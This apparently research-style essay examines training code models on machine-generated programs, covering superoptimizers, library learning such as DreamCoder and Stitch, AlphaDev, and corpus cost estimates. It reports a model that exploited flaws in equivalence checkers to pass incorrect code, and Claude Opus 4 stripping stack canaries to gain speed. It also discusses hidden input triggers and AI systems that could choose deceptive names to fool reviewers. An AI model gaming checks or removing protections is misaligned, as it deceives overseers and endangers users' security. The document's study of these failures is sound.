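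Whether a model could plan a program with many parts is much less certain. Renaming, minifying and obfuscating all leave a program's functions in place, so the experiments above don't measure what happens when the functions are gone. Superoptimized programs rarely exceed a dozen instructions and contain no functions, and most long evolved programs copy repeated code instead of putting it in a function. A model could hardly learn from these how to divide a large task into smaller ones. It might learn this from functions that a search program discovers without human examples.

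There is more evidence on editing and maintenance, but all of it comes from testing models that had trained on ordinary code. Hrubec and Cito (2026), in *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification*, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. GPT-5-mini resolved 50% of them when it saw the original code and 38% when it saw a minified version, which was 42% shorter. They also tested each change separately with GPT-4.1 on 100 of the tasks:

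| Change to the code | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Comments removed | 45 |
| Documentation inside functions removed | 43 |
| Function names shortened | 42 |
| Import statements removed | 39 |
| Variable names shortened | 38 |
| Variable names shortened, with a table of the originals | 43 |

With only 100 tasks and some randomness in every run, differences of a few points mean little. Still, it makes sense that variable names matter more than comments, since bug reports often mention names from the code, which help the model find the right place. A bug report about machine-generated code could give only inputs and wrong outputs.

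Copied code is also harder to change. Suppose a program uses the same 20-instruction routine in 50 places. If the routine is a function, it takes about 70 instructions, counting one for each call, and a programmer can correct it with one edit. If it is copied into each place, it takes 1,000 instructions and needs 50 edits, and an optimizer may have merged each copy with the surrounding code differently. This doesn't matter for short programs, because the search can run again with a new specification.

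In tests, the ability to explain a result in words suffers most, as the class summaries show. Training experiments in *Comparing the Pre-trained Models of Source Code by Re-pre-training* support this. Natural language was important for learning to summarize code, while information about the code's structure made no significant difference. The most effective training task was based on method names. A model without human language could still produce a proof or a step-by-step record of the program's execution, but not an explanation of why anyone would want the result.

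Predicting what a program does when it runs depends least on human features of the code. Gupta and colleagues trained a model on 10 billion tokens of programs with records of their execution. Its predicted records for new programs overlapped 13.55% with the correct ones, compared with 0.44% for a model trained on ten times as much ordinary code. Some of the difference must come from the first model having seen the format of the records in training. A search program can produce unlimited data of this kind because it already runs its candidates.

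### Checking code that people cannot read

A reviewer who reads `count_active_users` knows what the function is supposed to do and can compare that with what it does. With superoptimized code, the reviewer can see only what the code does. Reading can also reveal problems that tests miss. Suppose a program works correctly except when its input is one particular 64-bit number. A computer trying a billion random inputs a second for a year would have about a 0.2% chance of finding that number. In ordinary code, a comparison with an unexplained constant would make a reviewer suspicious. In superoptimized code, such a constant is weaker evidence of a problem, because correct programs can be full of them, as Massalin's decimal converter is.

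Testing or proof therefore has to replace review. Testing is easy for signum on 32-bit numbers, because a computer can try all 4.3 billion inputs in seconds or minutes. For larger inputs, a solver can sometimes prove that the program meets its specification, which would also rule out the hidden trigger. But neither method can find a mistake in the specification. Wang, Pradel and Liu, cited by Hrubec and Cito, found that AI-written corrections can pass all the tests and still not do what the developers intended. Souper's optimizations caused similar trouble when they followed the rules of C more literally than programmers expected.

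Code without decomposition is also harder to check. If a program has ten separate functions with 100 relevant cases each, testers can check them with 1,000 tests, plus some for the connections. If an optimizer has merged the functions, any case in one part may affect any other, so there are 100¹⁰ combinations. Proofs of large programs also rely on dividing the program into parts, each with its own specification.

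A counterargument is that a system that knows nothing about people can be audited more independently, because it can't tailor its output to its inspectors. An AI that understands its reviewers could choose names and comments that make bad code look good, and Shen and colleagues' results on misleading names suggest that AI reviewers would be easy to mislead this way. Reviewers can remove some of this influence from ordinary code by replacing the names before they read it, but they also lose the helpful names, and a system that understands its reviewers could still arrange the code itself to hide a problem.

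Whether readability or the author's ignorance of people matters more depends mainly on the specification. If the specification is complete and a solver can prove that the program satisfies it, neither adds much, because the proof is valid whoever wrote the program. This is the case for arithmetic routines and small circuits. Random tests also work regardless of what the author knows about people, because the author can't predict which inputs a random generator will pick. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 300 random tests will miss the problem only about 5% of the time.

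A system's ignorance of how people test and judge its work helps most when people choose the tests or judge the results by eye. A system that knows which cases testers usually try could get those right and fail elsewhere. Without that knowledge, it can't favor those cases unless the search that produced its code used the same tests. The code can be unreadable as long as people can inspect the result, for example by running a bridge design through an independent simulation.

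Readable code is more valuable when nobody can write down everything the program should do. Software for a hospital or a tax office has to meet many unstated expectations, and reviewers often notice a missing one only when they see how the code handles a case. Having the code written by a system that knows nothing about people doesn't make up for code that reviewers can't read, because such a system will violate these expectations by accident. The case for using one gets stronger only if reviewers have good reason to think a more knowledgeable system would deceive them.

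A separate model trained on human text could add names and comments for the reviewers, as ObscuraCoder learned to do for obfuscated programs. The domain-restricted model would never see them, so it would still lack knowledge of people. But the names would be guesses about code no person designed, and a wrong name could mislead a reviewer as badly as a deliberately false one. Reviewers would have to turn each guess into a specification and test it.

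## Reusable functions discovered without human programmers

Programmers divide code into functions partly because of human limits. Functions also reduce the amount of code needed, which could matter to any programmer, human or not. If a search that uses no information about people divides its code in similar ways, a corpus could contain abstractions without human structure.

A superoptimizer has little reason to create functions because it measures each program separately. Moving code that is used only once into a function just makes a program longer. Functions save length when many programs share the same code, so a search has to count the length of the whole collection to find them.

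### When a function is worth adding

Library learning is the automatic discovery of reusable functions from a body of programs or tasks. Most systems treat it as compression. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, measure the value of a new function by how much shorter it makes the programs, minus the length of its definition. If every use saves the same amount, this is

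gain = n · (s − c) − d

where n is the number of uses, s the number of symbols the function replaces each time, c the number of symbols a call adds, and d the length of the definition. The following example is adapted from theirs. It counts numbers, variables, operators and function names, but not brackets or commas.

| Original | With f(a, b) = 3 + a * b | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| `3 + (2 + 4) * 2` | `f(2 + 4, 2)` | 7 → 5 |
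| `3 + 4 * (3 + x)` | `f(4, 3 + x)` | 7 → 5 |
| `2 * (3 + x * (2 + 1))` | `2 * f(x, 2 + 1)` | 9 → 7 |

Each call replaces three symbols (3, + and *) with one. The body of f has five symbols, so the gain is 3 · (3 − 1) − 5 = 1. With two uses the gain would be −1, so the function would not be worth adding. With 100 uses the gain would be 195. A more general function, 3 + b, fits in four places but replaces only two symbols in each, and its gain is also 1.

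### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that builds a library while it learns to solve tasks. A task is usually a few examples of inputs and outputs, such as lists of numbers and the same lists sorted. The system starts with some basic operations and a neural network that learns to predict which functions a task will need. It then repeats three steps.

First, it tries to solve each task by testing programs in order of the probability the network assigns them, and it keeps up to five that work.

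Second, it compresses the solutions. It looks for the library L that minimizes

length of L + Σ (length of each solution, rewritten as briefly as possible using L)

The rewriting matters because two programs can share an idea without sharing a complete piece of code. One of the paper's examples involves doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. In simplified notation, where `cons` puts an item at the front of a list:

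```
double(l) = if empty(l) then [] else cons(first(l) + first(l), double(rest(l)))
lower(l)  = if empty(l) then [] else cons(first(l) - 1, lower(rest(l)))

map(g, l) = if empty(l) then [] else cons(g(first(l)), map(g, rest(l)))
```

The first two programs differ in the middle. Turning that part into a parameter, g, gives `map`, which applies any function to every item of a list and is standard in modern programming languages. This pair has about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings within the system's limits. DreamCoder can search them in minutes because it stores each shared part only once.

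Third, it trains the network. Half of the training examples are tasks the system has already solved. For the other half, it runs random programs made from the library, treats their results as new tasks, and searches for the simplest solution to each. These invented tasks are necessary because there are usually only 100 to 200 real ones, too few to train a network. As the library improves, the random programs become more varied, so the network learns more from them.

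On 109 training tasks about lists, DreamCoder added about 20 functions to its library, each building on earlier ones. It discovered `filter`, which keeps the items that pass a test, and used it to find the maximum of a list. It then used the maximum function to find the nth largest number, and used that function to sort a list. The sorting program needs five function calls with the learned library and 32 with the original operations. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding the longer version by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years.

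This way of sorting is short but slow, because it searches the list again for every position. A programmer who cared about speed would choose another method, but the system built its library to minimize the length of the code.

A later version of *DreamCoder* (2021) reports that the full system solved nearly all the picture-drawing and block-tower tasks it had not trained on. When either the library or the network was removed, it never solved more than 60%. Across all areas, systems with deeper libraries, in which learned functions call other learned functions, solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.79). This correlation is weaker evidence, since both depth and skill increase during training.

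In the list experiment, DreamCoder started with `map` and several other standard functions. In a harder test, Ellis and colleagues gave it only basic operations from the 1959 version of the language Lisp, including recursion, which lets a function call itself. It solved all 20 tasks after about a year of processor time, spread over 64 processors. It first discovered `fold`, which combines the items of a list into one result, and then `unfold`, which builds a list from a starting value. It defined its other list functions, including `map`, `filter` and `length`, in terms of these two. Computer scientists had already shown that `fold` and `unfold` are, in a precise sense, the most basic operations on lists.

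### Faster library learning

DreamCoder's rewriting step becomes too slow for long programs. Stitch, a tool by Bowers and colleagues, builds a function directly, starting from an empty pattern and filling it in one piece at a time. Adding a piece never increases the number of places where the pattern fits, so the total length of the code in those places is an upper limit on what any completed version could save. If Stitch has already found a function that saves 100 symbols, it can discard a partial pattern whose matches total 80.

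On DreamCoder's own tasks, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder, used less than a hundredth of the memory, and usually compressed the programs at least as well. Stitch also found up to ten functions in each of eight collections of 250 longer programs for technical drawings and block towers, taking at most about a minute on average. These functions made programs it had not seen 2.55 to 11.57 times shorter. DreamCoder found no functions in these collections, even with hours of computing time. But the collections' designers had deliberately given the programs a hierarchical structure, so the result shows that Stitch can recover such structure, not that programs in general have it.

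Stitch matches only the form of the code, so it can't extract a shared doubling function from 2 · 8 and 7 · 2 unless another tool reorders one of them first. For the same reason, it can't discover functions like `map` by itself. A prototype that added some of DreamCoder's rewriting learned most of these functions in less than 2% of DreamCoder's computing time.

People may choose functions differently from algorithms that compress past solutions. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, asked 60 people to build a series of patterns on a 10-by-10 grid from simple shapes and operations. Participants could save any intermediate pattern as a helper for later tasks. For half of them, each new pattern extended an earlier one, and a compression algorithm chose helpers about as well as people did. For the other half, the patterns came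 in groups of four that shared a hidden part, and people's helpers shortened the solutions to the whole series, including patterns still to come, more than helpers chosen by the algorithm or the language model GPT-5.2.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose functions for the tasks they expect as well as the tasks they have seen. The comparison used the functions that participants saved most often, so it describes the group better than it describes any individual. If this conclusion holds for programming, a library written by people contains information about the tasks they expected. Learning a library from one unchanging source of random tasks would not require predicting later tasks, because they would resemble earlier ones.

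### Functions from a superoptimizer's discarded programs

A superoptimizer examines far more programs than it keeps, and some of the discarded ones contain useful parts. Regehr, Briles and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning*, built GrowLibm to find them. It uses Herbie, a superoptimizer that rewrites short numerical calculations, called kernels, to make them faster or more accurate. For each kernel, Herbie typically considers thousands of equivalent programs. GrowLibm collects these before Herbie discards most of them, cuts them into smaller expressions, merges equivalent ones, and ranks the rest by

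score = frequency · urgency / size

Frequency is how often the expression came up in the search. Urgency is how inaccurate it remains after Herbie has tried to improve it. Dividing by size favors short expressions, which are easier to implement and more likely to be reusable.

One of the functions GrowLibm found is log((1 + x) / (1 − x)), which appears in several map projections. If x is 10⁻¹⁷, the correct answer is about 2 · 10⁻¹⁷, but a computer using 64-bit floating-point numbers rounds both 1 + x and 1 − x to 1, so it returns 0. Some of the original code has the fraction upside down, and GrowLibm detects that one function can serve both versions.

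GrowLibm proposed 12 functions for three scientific programs dealing with map projections, fluid properties, and spacecraft. Herbie used ten of them once they were implemented. By Herbie's estimates, kernels became up to 2.2 times faster at the same accuracy. One kernel's accuracy, measured by how many bits of the result are reliable, rose from 56.0% to 93.5%. Complete map projections changed less in speed, from 5.1% faster to 6.5% slower, though the slower ones gained accuracy.

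People still influenced this search. They had written all 144 kernels, and GrowLibm produced only the formulas for the new functions. A student implemented them using an expert's instructions and an AI model, GPT-5.3 Codex. Some of the formulas were already familiar, including √(x² + y²), which is in standard libraries, and a function long associated with the Mercator map projection. The three programs had none of the proposed functions in common, which suggests that the choice of functions depends heavily on the work people want done.

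### Functions and modules in evolved designs

In the 1990s John Koza, who popularized genetic programming, introduced automatically defined functions. Each program in the population has a main tree and one or more function trees, which the main tree can call repeatedly. Selection acts on the whole program, so a function spreads if the programs that call it do well.

Koza's standard example was parity, which means working out whether an even or odd number of inputs are 1. The useful building block is exclusive or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Using the functions from Langdon's multiplexer trees, it is

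```
XOR(a, b) = AND(OR(a, b), NAND(a, b))
```

Without a reusable function, every XOR needs two copies of each argument, so a balanced tree for eight-input parity takes 127 nodes. With XOR as a function, the main tree takes 15 nodes and the definition takes 7. Koza found that such functions made the search easier, and the advantage grew with the number of inputs. But parity is well suited to reusable functions because it repeats the same operation. In the basic method, a person also still decides how many functions each program has and how many inputs they take.

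Evolution can also divide a design into parts without being told to. Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved logic circuits while switching between two goals:

```
(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)
(x XOR y) OR  (z XOR w)
```

Evolution tends to produce tangled circuits when the goal is fixed, but when the goals alternated, the circuits became modular, with many connections within clusters and few between them. The goals favored modules because they had subproblems in common, so a circuit with a separate part for each XOR could switch goals by changing only how it combined the results. Changing goals do not always increase modularity. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks did not become more modular, even when only half of the target changed.

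*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2012) found that a fixed goal can also produce modules if selection penalizes long connections. The researchers evolved networks to decide whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained certain patterns. They selected some populations only for correct answers and others also for shorter connections. The table gives medians or percentages after 25,000 generations, except for the last row, which comes from a separate test of networks that had already solved the first goal.

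| | Correct answers only | With a connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that separated left and right inputs | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt to a related goal | 65 | 3 |

A connection cost also increased modularity on a task that required information from all eight pixels together, though less than on the original task. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that it also produces modules within modules. These effects do not depend on a human reader. However, a module in these networks is not a function that a program can call from many places. And when superoptimizers penalize program length instead of connections, they often merge parts rather than separate them.

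### Why the results resemble human functions

This resemblance may arise because functions like `map` and `fold` are useful to any programmer, or because people put them there by choosing the tasks and the basic operations.

The best evidence for the first explanation is `fold`. A list is either empty or an item followed by another list, and `fold` specifies what to do in each case. Any system that processes many lists and is optimized for short code would benefit from discovering it. Massalin's idioms, which recurred in separate searches, also suggest that some reusable ideas come from the structure of the problem and the machine. Clune and colleagues' networks became modular without any reward for being easy to understand.

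The second explanation has strong support too. DreamCoder's 20 Lisp tasks resembled exercises from introductory programming courses, which teachers choose partly to give students practice with standard list functions. People also invented Lisp's lists and the operations on them. In the larger list experiment, the starting operations included tests for prime and square numbers. DreamCoder learned the inverse-square law, which describes both gravity and electric force, from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities taken from students' revision sheets.

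Learned libraries may seem more like human-written ones than they are, because researchers easily recognize a familiar function such as `filter` but pay less attention to an unfamiliar one that has no name. DreamCoder's drawing library, for example, contained some curves that were useful for many pictures but harder to interpret.

The first explanation is plausible for a few very general functions, and the second almost certainly accounts for specialized ones such as those for map projections. Compression can find only what the programs have in common, and in all these experiments people chose the programs or the tasks.

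An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the tasks and the basic operations independently. Random tasks could come from running short random programs, and random operations from small, arbitrarily chosen instruction sets that can still compute anything. The table shows what each explanation predicts about how often functions from human libraries would appear:

| Tasks | Basic operations | If useful to any programmer | If people put them there |
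|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | Designed by people | often | often |
| Random | Designed by people | often | less often |
| Chosen by people | Random | often | less often |
| Random | Random | often | no more than by chance |

All the library learning results described here belong in the first row. The researchers would have to list the human functions in advance and compare functions by what they compute, since the code would look different in each language. They would also need to measure how often random functions of similar length match the list, and to repeat the experiment many times, because some conventions arise by chance. In one test, DreamCoder's network learned to group additions consistently, but its random starting weights determined whether it grouped them to the left or to the right.

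A negative result would be harder to interpret, since a search might fail to find `fold` because its tasks never required it. The random tasks would have to be complex enough for reusable functions to help solve them, without a person selecting those tasks that look sensible.

### Consequences for a corpus

If the first explanation is right, a corpus meant to reveal nothing about people can safely contain functions like `map`, which would come close to meeting Dalrymple's alien-builders criterion. If the second is right, a learned library summarizes the work people wanted done. From a library with functions for map projections, for example, a reader could infer that its makers live on a round planet and draw flat maps of it.

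The safer remedy is to change the tasks, because leaving out the library would not solve this problem. If the tasks reveal something, the programs that solve them can reveal it too, even when every library function has been copied back into the places that call it. The library only makes the information easier to find.

The settings of a library learner need similar care. *ReLay* (2026), which learns functions for drawing circuit layouts, limits each function to eight parameters to keep it readable. Each function must also be used in programs from at least three independent design groups, so that the library records practices that designers share. These rules suit a tool for engineers, but in a corpus without human structure they would select for the structure that the developers want to exclude. A rule based only on length would avoid this, and the learned functions could have numbers instead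 of names.

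## Building a corpus for a domain-restricted model

Nobody seems to have built a large corpus of superoptimized code, but the running times of existing tools give a rough estimate of the compute needed to build one. The estimate depends on how many tokens the corpus needs and, even more, on how different its programs have to be from one another.

### The price of a billion tokens

Schkufza and colleagues ran STOKE, the random-search superoptimizer, on 40 dual-core machines for up to 30 minutes in each of its two phases. One short program therefore cost at most 40 · 2 · 1 = 80 core-hours. Their main example has 11 instructions, or 33 tokens at three tokens per instruction:

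80 / 33 ≈ 2.4 core-hours per token

Generating a billion tokens at STOKE's rate would take 2.4 billion core-hours, or about 28 years on 10,000 cores. At two cents per core-hour, that would cost $48 million. A billion tokens is a small corpus by current standards. Gupta and colleagues trained one of their models on an extra 600 billion tokens of ordinary code, and generating that much code at STOKE's rate would cost $29 billion.

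Several things should reduce this. STOKE ran on 1.8 GHz processors more than a decade ago, and a current core might do five times as much work, although that factor is a guess. A tool can also reuse stored results, as Bansal and Aiken's did. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe EPSO, a superoptimizer that turns each improvement it finds into a general rule. They collected rules from 20% of a set of programs and applied them to the rest. In the three projects the programs came from, the rules alone achieved 87%, 56% and 79% of the savings a new search would have found. Stored results might therefore cover about three quarters of a corpus. EPSO also tries short programs systematically and abandons hopeless ones early, which made it about nine times faster (89% less time) than K2, a random-search tool for the same kind of code.

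| Step | Assumption | Core-hours per billion tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOKE as published | 80 core-hours for 33 tokens | 2.4 billion | $48 million |
| Faster hardware | a core does five times as much | 480 million | $9.7 million |
| Caching | stored results cover three quarters | 120 million | $2.4 million |
| Cheaper search | nine times faster | 13 million | $270,000 |

At the final rate, 600 billion tokens would cost about $160 million, which a large AI company could afford. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. The savings may not multiply as they do in the table, because caching and faster search probably both help most with the same easy cases.

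Caching also helps less than it seems to, because a stored rule produces the same instructions every time. Three quarters of the tokens would repeat code the model had already seen. The other 250 million tokens would be solutions to about 7.6 million different tasks. Compiled human-written code could supply that many tasks, but they would contain human information. Random programs could also supply tasks, but many would be trivial.

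### Two collections of assembly code

Researchers have so far taken their tasks from human-written code. For *Learning to Superoptimize Real-World Programs* (2021), Shypula, Yin and colleagues began with 1.61 million C functions from public GitHub projects. They compiled each function both without optimization and with gcc -O3, and kept 25,141 functions that they could test and that passed several checks. No version of a function is longer than 512 tokens, so the optimized half of the collection has at most 13 million tokens.

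The SILO method first trains a small transformer to turn the unoptimized version of a function into the gcc -O3 version. The model then generates new versions. Whenever one appears to be correct and has a lower estimated running time than gcc's version, it replaces gcc's version in the training data, and the model trains on it.

Two automatic equivalence checkers accepted SILO's improvements over gcc for 8.3% of 3,129 functions it had not trained on. Shypula and colleagues then read the programs and reduced this to 5.9%, or about 185 functions. The model had learned to exploit errors in the checkers, mostly by deleting the code that follows a branch. In one case, it deleted part of a test for a full stop followed by a line break, which marks the end of a message in the email protocol SMTP. The original instructions contain the numbers 46, 13 and 10, the character codes for a full stop and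 the two line-break characters, which hint at the test's purpose even without the function's name.

In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) built a collection of longer programs by compiling 8,072 C programs submitted to programming contests. The compiled programs average 130 lines of assembly and include loops. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter language model, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that leads to a reward. The reward was zero if a program failed any of its tests (about nine on average), and otherwise equaled the program's speed relative to gcc's version.

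| | Programs that pass all tests | Average speed relative to gcc -O3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder before training | 61.4% | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4, without extra training | 51.5% | 1.43 |
| SuperCoder | 95.0% | 1.46 |
| SuperCoder, best of eight attempts | – | 1.93 |

SuperCoder depends heavily on the compiler. When Wei and colleagues gave it only the C source code, without gcc's assembly, none of its programs compiled. It had learned to improve existing assembly but not to write it from a specification.

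The tests also allow undesirable shortcuts. Wei and colleagues analyzed Claude Opus 4's changes to programs that still passed. In about a quarter of them, it had removed the stack canary, a check that detects some attacks on a program's memory. The tests didn't cover attacks, so the faster program counted as an improvement.

Both collections keep the tasks, algorithms and constants of the human-written programs they came from, and SuperCoder's starting model was also trained on human text and code. A developer could replace the C programs with randomly generated ones and train a model from scratch, as SILO does. Neither experiment shows how well that would work.

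### Sorting three, four or five numbers

Sorting a few numbers is a useful case because the task is short to state, needs no human-written examples, and has attracted several kinds of search. Sorting programs for long lists usually split them into short pieces and call a small routine, or kernel, to sort each piece. Programmers normally build such a kernel from compare-and-swap steps, which exchange two numbers if they are in the wrong order. On an Intel processor, one step takes four instructions:

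```
mov   s, a      copy a to a spare register
cmp   b, a      compare b with a
cmovl a, b      if b is smaller, copy it to a
cmovl b, s      if b was smaller, copy the old a to b
```

Three numbers need three such steps, or 12 instructions. Reading the numbers from memory and writing them back takes six more.

AlphaDev, a system from DeepMind, learned to write these kernels without a corpus of code. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned the task into a game in which each move adds one instruction, as described in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. After every move, an environment runs the unfinished program on test sequences and records the contents of the registers and memory. The reward depends on how much of the output is correct and on the program's length or speed. A neural network learns from earlier games which instructions look promising,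 and a tree search uses its predictions to choose the next move.

AlphaDev's kernel for three numbers saves one instruction. At the end of the usual sequence, the program has to find the smallest of three values A, B and C. But an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so

min(A, B, C) = min(A, B)

and the program can leave out an instruction. AlphaDev found a similar shortcut in a kernel for eight numbers. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2024), in *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*, then showed that all the improvements of this kind, for up to eight numbers, follow one general pattern. They worked out when a program can omit the instructions and used the pattern to shorten kernels for up to 128 numbers, far more than AlphaDev had handled.

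In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) found equally good kernels with an ordinary search on a notebook computer. Their kernels contain no constants and compare the inputs only with each other, so a program that sorts all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 sorts any three numbers and needs no separate proof. The search tracks all the orderings at once. It drops a partial program that has overwritten one of the numbers, can't finish within the remaining length, or has the same effect as one it has already seen.

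| Numbers to sort | Usual method, with memory access | AlphaDev, with memory access | Ullrich and Hack, without memory access | AlphaDev's time | Ullrich and Hack's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 instructions | 17 | 11 | 6 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 20 | 30 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | 33 | about 17.5 hours | 11 minutes |

The times are for finding one kernel, and AlphaDev also used far more hardware, with up to 16 specialized processor cores for training and 512 more processors to play the games. Ullrich and Hack's fastest settings do not guarantee the shortest program, but separate exhaustive searches proved that the minimum is 11 instructions for sorting three numbers and 20 for four, and the proof for four took two weeks. STOKE failed to find any correct kernel for three numbers when it started from scratch, so 80 core-hours does not guarantee a result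 even for a program of 11 instructions.

If Ullrich and Hack's search used eight cores throughout, their time for five numbers works out to 15 million core-hours per billion tokens. This is close to the last row of the cost table. The match is partly chance, because the rate for four numbers is more than a hundred times lower.

### Many programs, few ideas

A corpus builder could also collect every solution to a task, not just one. For three numbers, Ullrich and Hack found all 5,602 kernels of the minimum length. A general-purpose constraint solver could list the same kernels in 13 minutes. For four numbers, a search found more than 2.2 million in just over a week, though it may have missed some. At three tokens per instruction, those kernels come to about 134 million tokens, so eight notebooks could in theory produce a billion tokens in the same time.

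Most of this text would be repetition. The 5,602 kernels for three numbers use only 23 different combinations of instruction types, and many differ only in the order of their instructions or the names of their registers. The 2.2 million kernels for four numbers use only 63 combinations. One example of each would take up 3,780 tokens. Counted this way, a week on eight cores costs

8 · 168 / 3,780 ≈ 0.36 core-hours per token

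which is only about seven times less than STOKE's 2.4. This probably undercounts the variety, since two programs can use the same instruction types in different ways. Still, the cost of a useful corpus depends much more on new ideas than on new tokens, and Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp's general pattern suggests that even some of the different-looking shortcuts share one idea.

The repeated kernels still have some use because they differ in speed. In one test, the fastest kernel for three numbers took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest took 10.9, although both have 11 instructions. A model could learn from them which arrangements suit a particular processor. A corpus with only one shortest program for each task would omit these differences.

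### Four designs compared

A developer who wants a restricted model has at least four options. The ratings below are judgements based on experiments with parts of each design, since nobody has compared all four directly.

| Design | Capability | Cost | Remaining human information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated code alone | short programs for a known instruction set | moderate to very high, depending on variety | very little with random tasks, much more with tasks from human code |
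| Reinforcement learning with no corpus | strong on exactly specified tasks | high for each new task | mainly the choice of task, tests and instruction set |
| Generated data, then a little human code | broader, but limited by the human sample | low to moderate | whatever the human sample contains |
| Human code with its names removed | probably the broadest | very low | tasks, constants, algorithms and division into functions |

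If a model is trained only on machine-generated code, its corpus can contain only solutions that a search has already found. To be worth training, the model must find such solutions faster than the search does, or solve tasks that the search can't. Jin and Rinard's model learned to write correct programs for new Karel tasks, but the tasks were no harder than those in its training data. SILO gives some reason to expect more. As it trained on its own discoveries, it improved a growing number of functions, while a standard form of reinforcement learning kept improving the same five or six in the validation set.

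Reinforcement learning avoids the need for a corpus and explores more efficiently than random search. In the hardest sorting tasks, AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs, compared with up to 31 trillion for a version that used random search. Reinforcement learning can also discover new ways to divide up a task. For lists of two to four numbers, the human-designed program has a separate routine for each length and takes 66 instructions, while AlphaDev's shortest program takes 37. For lists of three or four numbers, one of AlphaDev's solutions sorts the first three and, if there is a fourth, uses a simplified routine to put it in place.

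However, AlphaDev learned each task separately, and training took up to two days. Its developers also chose rules for it, such as never making two comparisons in a row. For the task of decoding numbers in a Google data format, they chose 80 test inputs to cover common uses. These choices contain some information about people and their software, but far less than a corpus of human code does. To train one model for many tasks, a developer could generate the tasks from random programs, which would also remove most of the human choices.

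Training on generated data first and then adding a little human code could greatly reduce the training needed, since this kind of warm-up helps most when real data is scarce. But even a small sample can contain a lot of human information. At the 3.5 bits per token that Hindle and colleagues measured for Java, 100 million tokens hold up to 350 million bits, or about 44 megabytes, whereas the short description of a search program takes perhaps a thousand bytes. A warm-up might even make the problem worse, because a model that is already good at finding patterns can learn more about people from the same sample.

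Removing the names from human code is by far the easiest option, because a program can do it and billions of tokens are available. ObscuraCoder's results suggest that such code is useful for training, at least alongside ordinary code. The developer would also have to remove comments and text strings. The constants in the email function would remain, as would habits of syntax that can identify individual programmers. This design weakens a model's knowledge of people but can't come close to eliminating it.

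If the model must know nothing about people, the most promising choice is therefore to combine the first two designs. A search would solve random tasks, and a model would learn from the solutions and then guide the search towards harder tasks. Human code with the names removed would be better for a developer who mainly wants a model that programs well and has less exposure to human language. Training on generated data and then on human code makes sense only if the human sample can be very small, and the developer could remove the names from that sample too.

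### Suitable and unsuitable jobs

A restricted model suits jobs with a complete specification, short programs and an automatic check on the result. One such job is instruction selection, the part of compiling that chooses which processor instructions will carry out a calculation. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a C function uses a loop to count the ones in a binary number. gcc kept the loop, while Claude Opus 4 replaced it with `popcnt`, a single instruction that does the count. Knowing what `popcnt` does requires no knowledge of people. If a solver detects a mistake in the model's output, the compiler can keep its own version.

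Packet-filter bytecode is another good candidate. Linux can run small programs written in a simple instruction set called eBPF inside its kernel, the core of the operating system. eBPF was originally for filtering network traffic and is now also used for monitoring and security. Before a program runs, a verifier checks that it is safe and not too long. The superoptimizer EPSO divides the program into slices, each of which computes the value of one register or memory location, and looks for a shorter equivalent of each slice. It found 795 rewrite rules and made programs 24% shorter on average. On six programs where speed matters, it reduced the estimated running time by an average of 6.6%.

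Some of what a model would have to learn here is arbitrary but not human. For example, writing two neighboring 8-bit values as one 16-bit value is usually a good shortcut, but the verifier rejects it if the address is not a multiple of 16 bits. The way EPSO stores rules also incidentally removes some human information. It renumbers the registers and records only the distances between memory addresses, so a rule no longer shows where in a network packet the original program was reading. The choice of which rules to collect still reflects what people do with their networks. The corpus is also tiny, since 795 rules would amount to fewer than 50,000 tokens even at 20 instructions each.

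Small circuits offer far more data without any human choice of tasks. There are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) functions with five binary inputs and one output. If the shortest circuit for each takes ten gates on average, at three tokens per gate, a complete collection would have about 130 billion tokens. Here too, most of it would be repetition. Reordering the inputs, inverting any of them and inverting the output gives up to 120 · 32 · 2 = 7,680 versions of the same function, so there may be as few as 560,000 functions that differ in other ways. Their circuits would take about 17 million tokens. A model could use what it learned from them to improve small parts of larger circuits, and a solver could check each replacement.

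Ordinary search already works for all three jobs without a trained model. A model would be most useful on problems slightly too hard for that search. For example, EPSO timed out on some large slices after ten minutes, and a model might suggest candidates for them.

Using the model on programs with complicated branches and loops is riskier, since SILO's model found ways to get incorrect code past the checkers for such programs. Security-sensitive code is unsuitable unless the specification covers the protections as well as the output, because the model may otherwise remove them, as Claude removed the stack canaries. The model would be little use for tasks that depend on library names, requests in English or unwritten expectations, such as writing a web service or fixing a program from a bug report.
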